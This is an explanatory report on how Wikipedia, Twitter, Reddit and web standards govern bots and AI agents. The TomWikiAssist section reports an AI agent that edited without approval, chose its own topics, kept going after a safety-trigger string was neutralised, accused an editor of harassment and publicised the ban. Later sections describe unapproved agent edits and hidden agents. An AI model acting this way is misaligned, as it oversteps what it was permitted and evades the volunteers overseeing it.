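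2. The editor posts a public request that says exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, and links to discussions showing that other editors want this done.
3. Anyone may comment. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task. The account then gets a "bot" flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes.

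A completely new task usually needs a new request. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. It can slow down automatically when Wikipedia's database servers fall behind.

Many Wikipedia bots have a stop button on their user page, so a stranger who notices a problem can often stop the program. If there is no button, an administrator can block the bot's account. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had no procedure for disconnecting their faulty router.

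The operator of a Wikipedia bot must repair any damage it causes and answer complaints. Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, note that the approvals group, which dates from 2004, can revoke a bot's approval if its operator ignores concerns. Operators don't have to give their legal names or carry insurance. The system relies on operators being established editors who would lose their standing if they ran a harmful bot.

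The policy also covers bots that make edits when another editor asks them to, which are similar to delegated agents. Ideally, such a bot uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act through someone's account without their password, so the edit appears under that person's name. If the bot uses its own account, it must verify who gave the instruction and publish that editor's username with the edit, so that the page history shows both the bot and the person who instructed it.

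Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, found 2,164 bots listed on English Wikipedia but could match only 1,710 to account numbers. Citing earlier research, they put bots' share of edits at about 15%. That figure may be out of date, since *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) gives the same share for all language editions in 2014. A few bots make a large share of bot edits. ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism, had made 6.4 million edits by June 2024, according to Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits.

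*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) calls Wikipedia's bots invaluable and considers their governance a success. But most of them follow simple rules, and Wikipedia's bot policy keeps them away from work that needs judgement. For example, it generally forbids bots to correct spelling without supervision, because they might change an unusual name or a deliberate misspelling in a quotation.

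### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes in detail. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own.

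One editor then posted a string of characters known to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent went silent. Another editor blocked the account. Some days later, that editor asked on the account's discussion page what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. When someone posted the string again, it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent accused an editor of harassment, and Wikipedia's administrators took away its access to the discussion page too. The agent then posted about the dispute on a blog.

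The bot policy already prohibited this, since every automated task needs approval, however slowly the program works. But TomWikiAssist was hard to notice because it edited at a human pace, and editors are used to spotting bots by their speed or volume. It was very unlikely to win approval anyway, because the approvals group considers one well-defined task at a time and the agent picked its own article topics. "I chose them," it wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

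It is unclear how much the agent decided on its own. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as a company's chief technology officer. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, the operator called the ban an overreaction and may have suggested the blogging. Editors had trouble investigating because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity. The approval process avoids this problem by having operators come forward under a username before the bot starts. If an operator skips the process, editors can block the account but have no operator to question.

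On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated text from articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that the proposal had overwhelming support. The previous guideline had banned only new articles written from scratch by AI. Editors may still use AI to suggest changes to their own writing and to help with translation. They had been debating AI text for months, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about such text were overwhelming editors. So the new rule wasn't simply a response to TomWikiAssist, although Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, did warn that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

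The rule governs text rather than agents, so an agent that only sorted articles into categories might not break it, but would still need approval as a bot. Neither rule helps much with an agent that hides. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through household internet addresses. Wikipedia tags edits made with many automated tools, but *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata* (Wang, Ahamed and Matthews, 2026) found that these tags don't yet capture generative AI.

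OpenAI may also have bypassed the process. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents it believed OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its wikis, though not on pages that general readers see. It also reported failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that might have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, also reports the unauthorised edits.

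### Programs that only read Wikipedia

Programs don't need approval to read Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation has more say over reading than the volunteers do. It stores copies of popular pages in five caching centres around the world, which serve most human readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages that the caches don't hold, so those requests go to the main data centres. In a slide presentation, Wikimedia attributes 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots. In 2025 the foundation put bots' share of page views at about 35%. By those figures, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive to serve.

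The bot policy forbids programs to copy large parts of Wikipedia page by page and directs them to complete copies of the database, which anyone can download free. Since 2021 the foundation has also sold a faster, more reliable feed through Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for the delivery, since the articles' licence lets anyone reuse them. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers.

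Scraping has continued anyway. Tech Digest's *Wikipedia slams AI firms for unauthorised scraping, demands fair use* reports that AI bots often disguised themselves as human visitors, and that real human traffic had fallen by 8%. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June 2026 that AI could not be trusted to edit articles directly. InternetUA reports that in the same interview, Wales urged AI companies to pay their fair share of server costs and said Wikipedia was starting to block those that behaved badly. Still, he thought agents could be useful for alerting editors to obscure news they might otherwise miss.

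### Twitter's new prices

Twitter opened its API in 2006, and outside developers built popular apps on it. The company tightened the terms several times before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. For example, in 2012 it limited how many users a new outside app could have. But in 2021 it gave approved academic researchers free access to its archive, with up to 10 million posts a month.

On 12 January 2023 Twitter cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other popular apps for reading and writing posts, without warning. A week later it changed its developer agreement to forbid products that substituted for its own app. On 2 February it announced that free API access would end in seven days, then postponed the change. The new plans arrived that spring:

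| Plan | Price per month | Posts a program could read per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic (closed in 2023) | Free | 10 million |
| Free | Free | Almost none |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | From $42,000, according to press reports | 50 million |

A researcher who had been reading 10 million posts a month for free would now need the Enterprise plan. Small customers on the Basic plan paid the equivalent of one cent per post, about 12 times the reported Enterprise rate.

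In autumn 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the changes. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, according to Reuters. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show what share of all research stopped.

The prices also affected public services. New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter in April 2023, and the company restored free access for weather, transport and emergency alerts a few days later. Leaving the platform could win an exemption for a large public body but not for a doctoral student.

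### Reddit and the Apollo app

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API. Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, learned the price on 31 May: $0.24 per 1,000 requests, starting on 1 July. Apollo was making about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed

7,000,000,000 × $0.24 / 1,000 = $1.68 million a month,

or about $20 million a year. Selig said that the image site Imgur charged him $166 for 50 million requests, for which Reddit wanted $12,000. He also said that in January Reddit had told him not to expect a change to the API for years. Apollo had customers who had already paid for a year's subscription, and he had 30 days to find a way to cover the new cost.

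Apollo, Reddit is Fun, Sync and BaconReader all closed on 30 June. Relay and Narwhal survived by charging subscriptions. Thousands of Reddit communities had shut in protest earlier that month, partly because their unpaid moderators relied on outside apps. Reddit exempted moderation tools and some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, but kept its price for other apps.

Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive of posts that many researchers used, and later restored its access only for use by moderators. Academics could still use the ordinary API within its free limits, but they lost a convenient way to search years of old posts.

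Reddit's free allowance was 100 requests a minute for each registered app, however many people used it. By Selig's count, the average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, about 0.2% of what the same allowance would have permitted if each user had their own. After Apollo closed, some people modified old apps to work with a personal API key, which in effect gave them a separate allowance. AI agents would face the same problem under a limit per company, because all of a company's users would share it.

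### Did the prices lead to more scraping?

There are signs that API users turned to scraping after Twitter introduced its new prices, but no good measurement of how many did. On 1 July 2023, a few months after the change, Musk limited how many posts people could read on Twitter, at first to 600 a day for most unpaid accounts. He blamed hundreds of organisations for scraping the site aggressively. Some of them may once have used the API, but Musk published no data, and AI companies' growing demand for text could also explain the scraping.

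Researchers had reasons not to switch to scraping. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, partly for scraping posts. A judge dismissed the case the following March, but a university lawyer might still have advised against the risk.

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, alleging that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If that is accurate, Perplexity had no licence but got the data another way. This doesn't show that it would have used a free API.

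High prices for access probably push some users into scraping, but Wikipedia's experience suggests that free access wouldn't end it. Scrapers burden Wikimedia's servers even though they could download the entire encyclopedia free, perhaps because it is easier to run one crawler on every site than to learn each site's interface.

### The companies' reasons

Privacy was a serious concern well before 2023. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook that used the official API to collect information about them and their friends. The quiz's developer passed this information to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Facebook had closed the feature that exposed friends' data before the scandal broke in 2018, and afterwards it restricted its APIs much further.

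The case is a good argument against careless interfaces. The quiz had an identifiable developer and Facebook's permission, yet Facebook could not recover the data once it had left the platform. But the remedy was to stop people from giving away their friends' information. A higher price wouldn't have done that, since a rich political client could have paid it. Privacy is a better reason for restricting archives such as Pushshift, which can keep posts that their writers have deleted from Reddit.

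Musk's main public argument for charging was that it would reduce spam. He said that scammers could create 100,000 bots because the API was free and had no identity checks, and that a charge of about $100 a month would help greatly. A charge does make disposable accounts more expensive, but the new free plan still let programs publish up to 1,500 posts a month and removed almost all read access. The plan was badly designed for fighting spam, because it let spammers keep publishing and mainly restricted researchers, who need to read posts.

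Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, openly wanted payment for AI training, arguing that Reddit shouldn't give its data to some of the world's largest companies for nothing. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Huffman's argument is a legitimate reason to charge AI developers, but a poor one for charging Apollo the same rate, since its requests came from people reading and writing on Reddit. Apollo did cost Reddit money, because its users didn't see Reddit's advertisements, but Reddit could have dealt with that separately, for instance by requiring outside apps to show the advertisements or share their revenue.

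### AI agents on X and Reddit

X allows some automation. Since 2022 the owner of an automated account has been able to label it and name the human account behind it, much as a Wikipedia bot's page names its operator. A program that posts through the API can therefore be both permitted and visibly automated. X treats agents that operate a user's ordinary account differently. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, threatened to ban anyone experimenting with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist.

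The threat of suspension may deter spammers, but it applied equally to someone whose agent only summarised the day's posts. Pattison and colleagues propose that platforms restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, and by the least restrictive means that works. X could limit how often an agent posts or require a label before suspending anyone. Wikipedia came closer to this standard with TomWikiAssist. It first stopped the account from editing articles, and removed its access to the discussion page only after more trouble there.

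Reddit has good reason to worry about hidden agents. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. That November, Reddit began requiring its approval for new API access, which developers could previously set up themselves. In March 2026 it announced a label for permitted automated accounts and said it would ask accounts that behaved suspiciously to confirm that a person ran them.

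A label like Reddit's shows readers that a program operates the account, while Wikipedia's March rule concerns how someone produced the text. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer breaks Wikipedia's rule but may not need a label on Reddit. For a delegated agent, the label is probably more useful, because other people can decide whether to reply without having to judge the writing.

### Depending on the owner's decisions

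Selig's experience shows why developers might hesitate to use a sanctioned interface. Apollo was identifiable and had permission, but it still faced a price it couldn't pay. An app that scrapes can also lose access overnight, but its developer expects that risk from the start. AI companies have less reason to register their agents if they think a platform will invite them in and then raise the price once users depend on them.

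The risk is greater when the owner competes with its customers. Twitter and Reddit had their own apps, which competed with those of outside developers, much as banks compete with some of the apps that use their data. The developers also had no independent body to appeal to.

Owners could reduce the risk and still charge for access. They could promise a year's notice of price rises, publish the same rates for everyone, and keep a free allowance for each user. EU banks must give three months' notice even of technical changes to their interfaces, while Selig had one month to prepare for a bill of $20 million a year. A contract could make such promises binding, though small developers rarely have the bargaining power to get one.

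Wikipedia's users are safer mainly because they can copy its content and use it elsewhere. In 2002, contributors to the Spanish edition feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements, so they copied the articles and started a rival encyclopedia. The licence still allows this. If the foundation set an absurdly high price for Enterprise, a competitor could legally sell a feed of the same articles. Nobody had a similar right to copy Reddit's content and run Apollo on the copy.

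Community control doesn't guarantee access for programs. English Wikipedia's editors rejected AI-written text about as firmly as Bier rejected automated accounts. But they decided after a public discussion, anyone can read the rule, and a bot operator whose request fails can appeal on a public noticeboard.

### What approval costs volunteers

At the usual limit of 20 edits a minute, one bot can make 28,800 edits a day. Checking each for ten seconds would take a person 80 hours. Wikipedia's volunteers avoid most of this work by examining the bot before it starts and then leaving most of its edits unchecked. This is reasonable when a bot does the same narrow task every time, because 50 good trial edits are good evidence of how it will handle the next 50,000.

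Trial edits are much less informative about an AI agent that writes on a new topic each time. It could produce 50 sound articles and invent a source in the next one. Volunteers would have to keep checking its work after approval, and tracing the sources for one article can easily take them longer than writing it takes the agent.

Enterprise customers' fees can help pay for Wikipedia's servers, but unpaid editors still review the bots, and there may not be enough of them. Reeves and colleagues studied almost 25 years of edits and found that participation in governance had declined relative to article writing, with a shrinking core of editors doing more and more of the governance work. They found little evidence that generative AI had changed that trend, but their data end in July 2025, before agents like TomWikiAssist appeared.

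## Technical designs for admitting agents to websites

Reddit could charge Apollo because the app's developer had registered with it. Registration works for a program that uses one platform, but a shopping agent may visit thousands of shops, and its developer can't sign up with each one first. Engineers and researchers have therefore proposed ways for a site to recognise and control an agent whose developer hasn't registered with it.

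The most widely used design is Web Bot Auth, a method for programs to sign their requests to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting it. A signature shows which service sent a request but not what the user allowed, so a complete design needs a second credential that shows the user's permission.

### One purchase, from permission to receipt

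Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a keyboard for at most $80. No single standard covers the whole purchase yet, but the existing proposals could fit together like this:

1. The user authorises the agent to buy one keyboard from the shop, for no more than $80, by Friday. This permission becomes a delegation credential, a digitally signed record that the agent can show but not alter.
2. The agent's developer has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website. The agent signs its order with the private key and attaches the signature, the address of the public key and the credential.
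3. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. The shop checks that the credential names this agent and this customer, covers the purchase and hasn't expired.
5. The shop applies its own policy. It might cap each developer's requests with a token bucket and ask the customer to confirm any unusual order.
6. The shop accepts the order, records who signed it and what the customer had allowed, and sends the customer a receipt.

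Steps 2 and 3 follow the working group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google. The credential comes from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). The last two steps resemble the advice to businesses and public services in *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026).

### What a signature proves

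If *m* is the text that the agent signs, the private key produces a signature

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*).

The shop then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text. Any program can use the name ChatGPT-User, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key.

The protection depends on what *m* includes. At a minimum, the agent signs the shop's domain, the address of its own public key, and the times when the signature starts and expires. Anyone who copied this signature could attach it to other requests to the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The agent can narrow the signature to one page and one type of request. For an order, it should also sign a code computed from the order's contents, or the signature won't cover the quantity and delivery address.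 The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

If a thief steals the private key, the developer can remove the matching public key from its website. But shops may keep using their saved copies until they next refresh them, which could take a day in the draft's example. The protocol gives the developer no way to warn every shop sooner.

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent is harmless, because a scraper can sign every request too. If a shop blocks it, the owner can buy a new domain for a few dollars and return with new keys. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them. A shop could give unknown signers a low rate limit until they have built up a good record, but that would also slow down honest newcomers.

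Another difficulty is that one company may sign for millions of users. If a shop blocks the company because one user is testing stolen cards, all the others lose access too. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that servers can identify the agent but not the person behind it. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent.

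A site could use a hash, a code computed from other data, to recognise a returning account without learning the customer's name. Ideally each shop would receive a different hash for the same person. Otherwise shops could combine their records and track that person across the web. Meunier and Major likewise warn that signing keys tied to individuals would make tracking easier.

### What the user's permission adds

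A delegation credential lets a site verify that its visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. South and colleagues propose building it from OAuth, which already lets programs use an account without its password, and OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm a person's identity to another.

A user can tell an agent to stay within a budget, but the shop doesn't know about that instruction. If the agent presents a credential that states the limit, the shop can enforce it. The shop would refuse a hijacked agent's attempt to buy a $500 gift card, but the agent could still make a bad purchase within the limit, such as a poor-quality keyboard for $79.

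The credential can also describe what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to review a patient's records. The medical portal gives the agent the doctor's full access, including to a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't watch. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that some information is missing. If the credential had included this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

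Turning ordinary language into enforceable limits is harder. "Buy a keyboard for under $80" might become a rule that allows one item from the keyboard category at a total price below $80. But the user may not have meant the $80 to include delivery, or may have wanted a particular layout. South and colleagues want software to translate such instructions into rules that people can audit. Users would need to read each rule before approving it, and they might not, just as Citigroup's trader failed to read a warning on his screen.

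### Which parts are in use

Companies adopted signatures before the standard was ready. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel, which host or protect websites, check the signatures. The IETF group adopted its first draft only in September 2026, and Lumar still describes signing as niche on the open web.

CHEQ, which sells protection against bots, reports that Google began signing agent requests in June 2026 and that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, began in May to let signed agents qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions. Shopify's policy gives developers a reason to identify their agents, and Amazon's shop has not offered one.

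Amazon's cloud business helps other companies' agents identify themselves to websites. Its hosted browser signs requests so that agents face fewer CAPTCHAs on sites that allow verified bots, according to Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. The feature was in preview when Amazon described it, and the company planned to issue separate keys to its customers.

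Meta's Muse agent began signing a small share of its requests around 12 October, about three weeks after Amazon blocked it and complained that it didn't identify itself. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security firm DataDome noticed the change. The timing doesn't prove that Amazon's block was the cause.

Proof of the user's permission is much less advanced. The Web Bot Auth draft leaves delegation to a future specification. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for agents that make payments, which share the aim of verifiable trust, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*. Many services, including EU banks, accept OAuth tokens, but there is no common credential that an agent could show to any shop.

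### A file of rules for agents

A site can also publish rules without checking anyone's identity. Robots.txt tells crawlers which pages they may read, but it can't express a rule about pressing a button. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json that can. This rule for a forum combines two of their examples:

```json
{
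  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": {
      "max_requests": 10,
      "window_seconds": 3600
    },
    "human_in_the_loop": true
  }
}
```

A forum's rules file could let an agent click the "post" button at most 10 times an hour and require a person to confirm each click. The agent's browser software checks the file before every click, so it would block an eleventh attempt before anything reached the forum. A prototype software library does this, and a companion tool writes the file from a site owner's plain-language instructions.

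Some rules, such as a ban on unsolicited messages, don't correspond to a button. Site owners can write these as plain-language guidelines for the AI model to interpret. A hostile site could use the guidelines to manipulate an agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text. The file can also direct agents to an API, which the team considers almost always better than clicking through pages.

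Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the file binds only agents willing to obey it, and they expect sites to combine it with blocking. They suspect that many agents would comply if given clear rules, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the ones that don't. Large search engines have mostly obeyed robots.txt because they benefit from good relations with sites, while scrapers often ignore it.

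A delegated agent probably falls in between. Its developer wants to avoid a block halfway through a purchase, and so has good reason to respect a rate limit. But if a shop forbids all agents to click "buy", a developer who complies has no product to offer there.

A site can check compliance with only some of the rules. The forum could easily detect an eleventh post, but it couldn't tell whether a person had confirmed the first ten. It would also need its own limit on the server, because if 1,000 users each ran an agent that kept its own count, the agents could publish 10,000 posts an hour without breaking the rule.

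### Access tiers based on the user

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. An agent could read articles that are free to everyone, within a rate limit, and would use a delegation token to read those covered by its user's subscription. Training a model on the articles has no human equivalent, so a company would need a licence to do it.

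Publishers would list these tiers in a file called agents.txt. In the sample file, a personal agent without a login may read 100,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, and 100,000 of them make up roughly 75,000 English words, which is plenty for one person's research. Publishers could charge by the token for further reading.

The agent would declare its purpose with each request, for example as personal use or training. Bandara and colleagues say their file, unlike robots.txt, wouldn't rely on voluntary compliance, because servers would enforce the tiers. But a server can enforce only the tier that matches the declared purpose. A training scraper could claim to be a personal agent, and the sample's ban on malicious bots would block only those that declared themselves malicious.

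A signature would help somewhat by showing which company made a false declaration. The publisher could also check the declaration against the agent's conduct. For example, an agent declared to be one person's assistant would have little reason to read 50,000 articles overnight.

Equal access also doesn't give the publisher equal revenue, since an agent may skip the advertisements. Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents could show their users the advertisements, but concede that the companies behind the agents would have little incentive to do so.

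### Making agents spend computation

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that doesn't require agents to identify themselves. An agent instead has to solve a word puzzle before it can enter. In one easy example, the clues describe an epic about the siege of Troy, the layering of social classes, a straight path in geometry, a research method used by anthropologists and the study of society. The answers are Iliad, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, and their first letters spell "isles".

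Harder puzzles use longer words and more obscure clues, so a model must generate a lot of text to solve them. The site prepares puzzles in advance and only has to compare the agent's word with the stored solution. Across the reasoning models tested, solving a puzzle took on average 6.4 times as many tokens as writing one. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle, and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve it.

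At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a challenge that cost the site 1 cent would cost an agent running DeepSeek R1 about 9 cents. A shopper might accept that. A scraper that faced a new challenge on each of 100,000 pages would pay about $9,200. But Kumar and colleagues also suggest letting an agent that passes a challenge keep its access for the rest of the session. If one session covered 1,000 pages, the scraper would face only 100 challenges and pay $9.20. The scraper's cost therefore depends far more on how many pages each challenge covers than on how hard the puzzle is.

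An attacker could also exploit the site's costs by requesting puzzles and abandoning them, spending almost nothing. Each abandoned puzzle would cost the site about a cent unless it reused puzzles, which would let attackers save the answers. The team admits that the cost is too high for many small sites and expects large companies to supply puzzles as a service.

The team also tested whether people could solve the puzzles:

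| Who tried | Successful attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| o3-mini through a web page | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3 through a web page | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |

These results show that scrapers couldn't cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. But a site that uses the puzzles also needs an easier way in for human visitors, such as a login, and agents that can pass as human will use that instead.

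The gates are also hardest on people who use cheap agents. In a separate test with puzzles of mixed difficulty, o3 solved 61%, while the small open model Gemma 3-4b solved 4%. A site can choose easier puzzles, but a scraper with a good model would then spend less to solve them. All the results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may need fewer tokens.

Charging agents would deter heavy use without wasting electricity, and the site would receive the payment. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Reasoning gates may still suit a site that wants to slow down anonymous agents without handling payments.

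### Tools in place of pages

An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages has to find the search box, type a query, read the results and work out which button to press. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which some Indian brokers already use, removes most of these steps. The shop runs a server that lists its tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. An agent might call a tool named search_products with the query "keyboard" and a maximum price of 80. The server would return names, prices and stock levels as structured data.

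The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent calls a tool, but an online shop still decides which agents may call its tools. South and colleagues found early MCP too limited to handle identity and delegation fully. Later versions added authorisation based on OAuth, so a server can require the user's permission before letting an agent place an order.

A site can also offer tools inside its ordinary pages. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, which would let a page register functions that an agent in the user's browser can call. On a shop's site, for example, the agent could add a keyboard to the basket in the user's logged-in session while the user watched. The shop could reuse the code behind its existing buttons, which should be less work than building a separate API. But the tools would run in the user's session, so the shop would still need to distinguish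 the agent's actions from the user's if it wanted to limit them separately.

### Whether agents need a separate interface

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared these approaches in four simulated online shops. Their agents searched for products, compared prices and placed orders. One kind of agent used the shops' ordinary pages. The others used MCP, a system called NLWeb that answers questions in plain language, or a searchable index of pages collected in advance. The researchers scored the products that each agent chose by F1, the same measure as in the FP-Agent experiment:

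| Average per task | Ordinary pages | The three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Tokens | 241,000 | 47,000 to 140,000 |
| Time | 291 seconds | 50 to 62 seconds |

Agents used 42% to 80% fewer tokens with the alternatives than on ordinary pages. At the same illustrative price of $2 per million, a task would cost about 48 cents on ordinary pages and 9 to 28 cents with the alternatives. The best single result, an F1 score of 0.87, came from an agent that used the index. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving agents clean text to search, which a shop can do without building a full API.

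Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference in speed. The o3 model passed their gates in 17 seconds through MCP and in 4 minutes 50 seconds through a web page, succeeding every time with both. The result shows how much time an agent can lose operating a page, although solving puzzles is not much like shopping.

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. An agent that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that mainly called APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%. The last result suggests that APIs often leave out things people can do on the page.

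These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the difference in success has probably shrunk as models have improved. The agents in the FP-Agent experiment could already do similar tasks on ordinary pages. The savings in time and tokens should last longer, because even a very capable model has to process the page.

Critics are largely right that capable agents don't need a separate interface to work. An interface makes them faster and cheaper to run, and gives the site more control. For a shop that gets ten orders a week from agents, these benefits may not justify the cost of building one.

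Agents will still use a shop's ordinary pages. Loosemore warns that some will act inside the customer's browser session and may look exactly like the customer. He therefore recommends safeguards on the action, which protect the customer even when the shop can't tell who is clicking. These include a spending cap, a new confirmation before anything irreversible, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

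### Who decides which agents to trust

EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomes efforts to protect sites from bots that overload them. But it opposes standards that let sites identify every bot cryptographically. It fears that sites will admit only programs on a preapproved list and charge for a place on it. That could shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups, and make it easier for sites to refuse competitors or critics.

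With Web Bot Auth, anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any site can check a signature without asking a central authority, so no such list is required. Meunier and Major argue that signing helps small developers, since the usual alternative is to buy a block of network addresses, which is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Their draft also says that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent.

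Sites can still demand signatures, and Loosemore's checklist for important requests from agents already includes the rule "No signature, no entry." Few small sites will want to assess thousands of signers themselves, so they will probably rely on a list from their security provider, and that provider could then exclude a developer from many sites at once. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would make such lists easier to build by defining a card on which each operator describes its agent's purpose and expected request rate.

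Cloudflare is in a particularly strong position because it carries more than 16% of internet traffic (cited in Bandara et al.) and one of its engineers co-wrote the signature draft. It also checks signatures, sets default blocking rules for new customers and is building a payment system for agents. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers support PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents. Their support could make the protocol less dependent on one company, but it could also help a few large firms set terms for everyone else. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but hasn't named its members, so outsiders can't judge whose interests it represents.

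Cloudflare already uses bot filters to control which programs reach its customers' sites, so it has much of this power without signatures. Signatures might make that power easier to challenge. Developers can't show that a filter was wrong when their agent fails a secret behavioural test, but if a site rejects a valid signature, they can at least prove who sent the request. This would help most if Cloudflare and its competitors published their criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let developers appeal.

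Sites could also give unlisted signers a small allowance, such as 60 requests an hour. That is enough for one shopper's agent, but a scraper would need about ten weeks to copy 100,000 pages. If the scraper's owner bought 100 domains at $10 each, the job would take about 17 hours and cost $1,000. A small allowance would keep the site open to newcomers while making bulk copying more expensive, though it wouldn't stop a company willing to pay.

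## The AI AGENT Act: a proposed legal duty to provide an interface

A signature lets a shop check which company sent an agent, but the shop can still turn the agent away. The AI AGENT Act, a proposed US bill, would take much of that choice away from the largest platforms by requiring them to give registered agents an interface and explain refusals on security grounds to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency.

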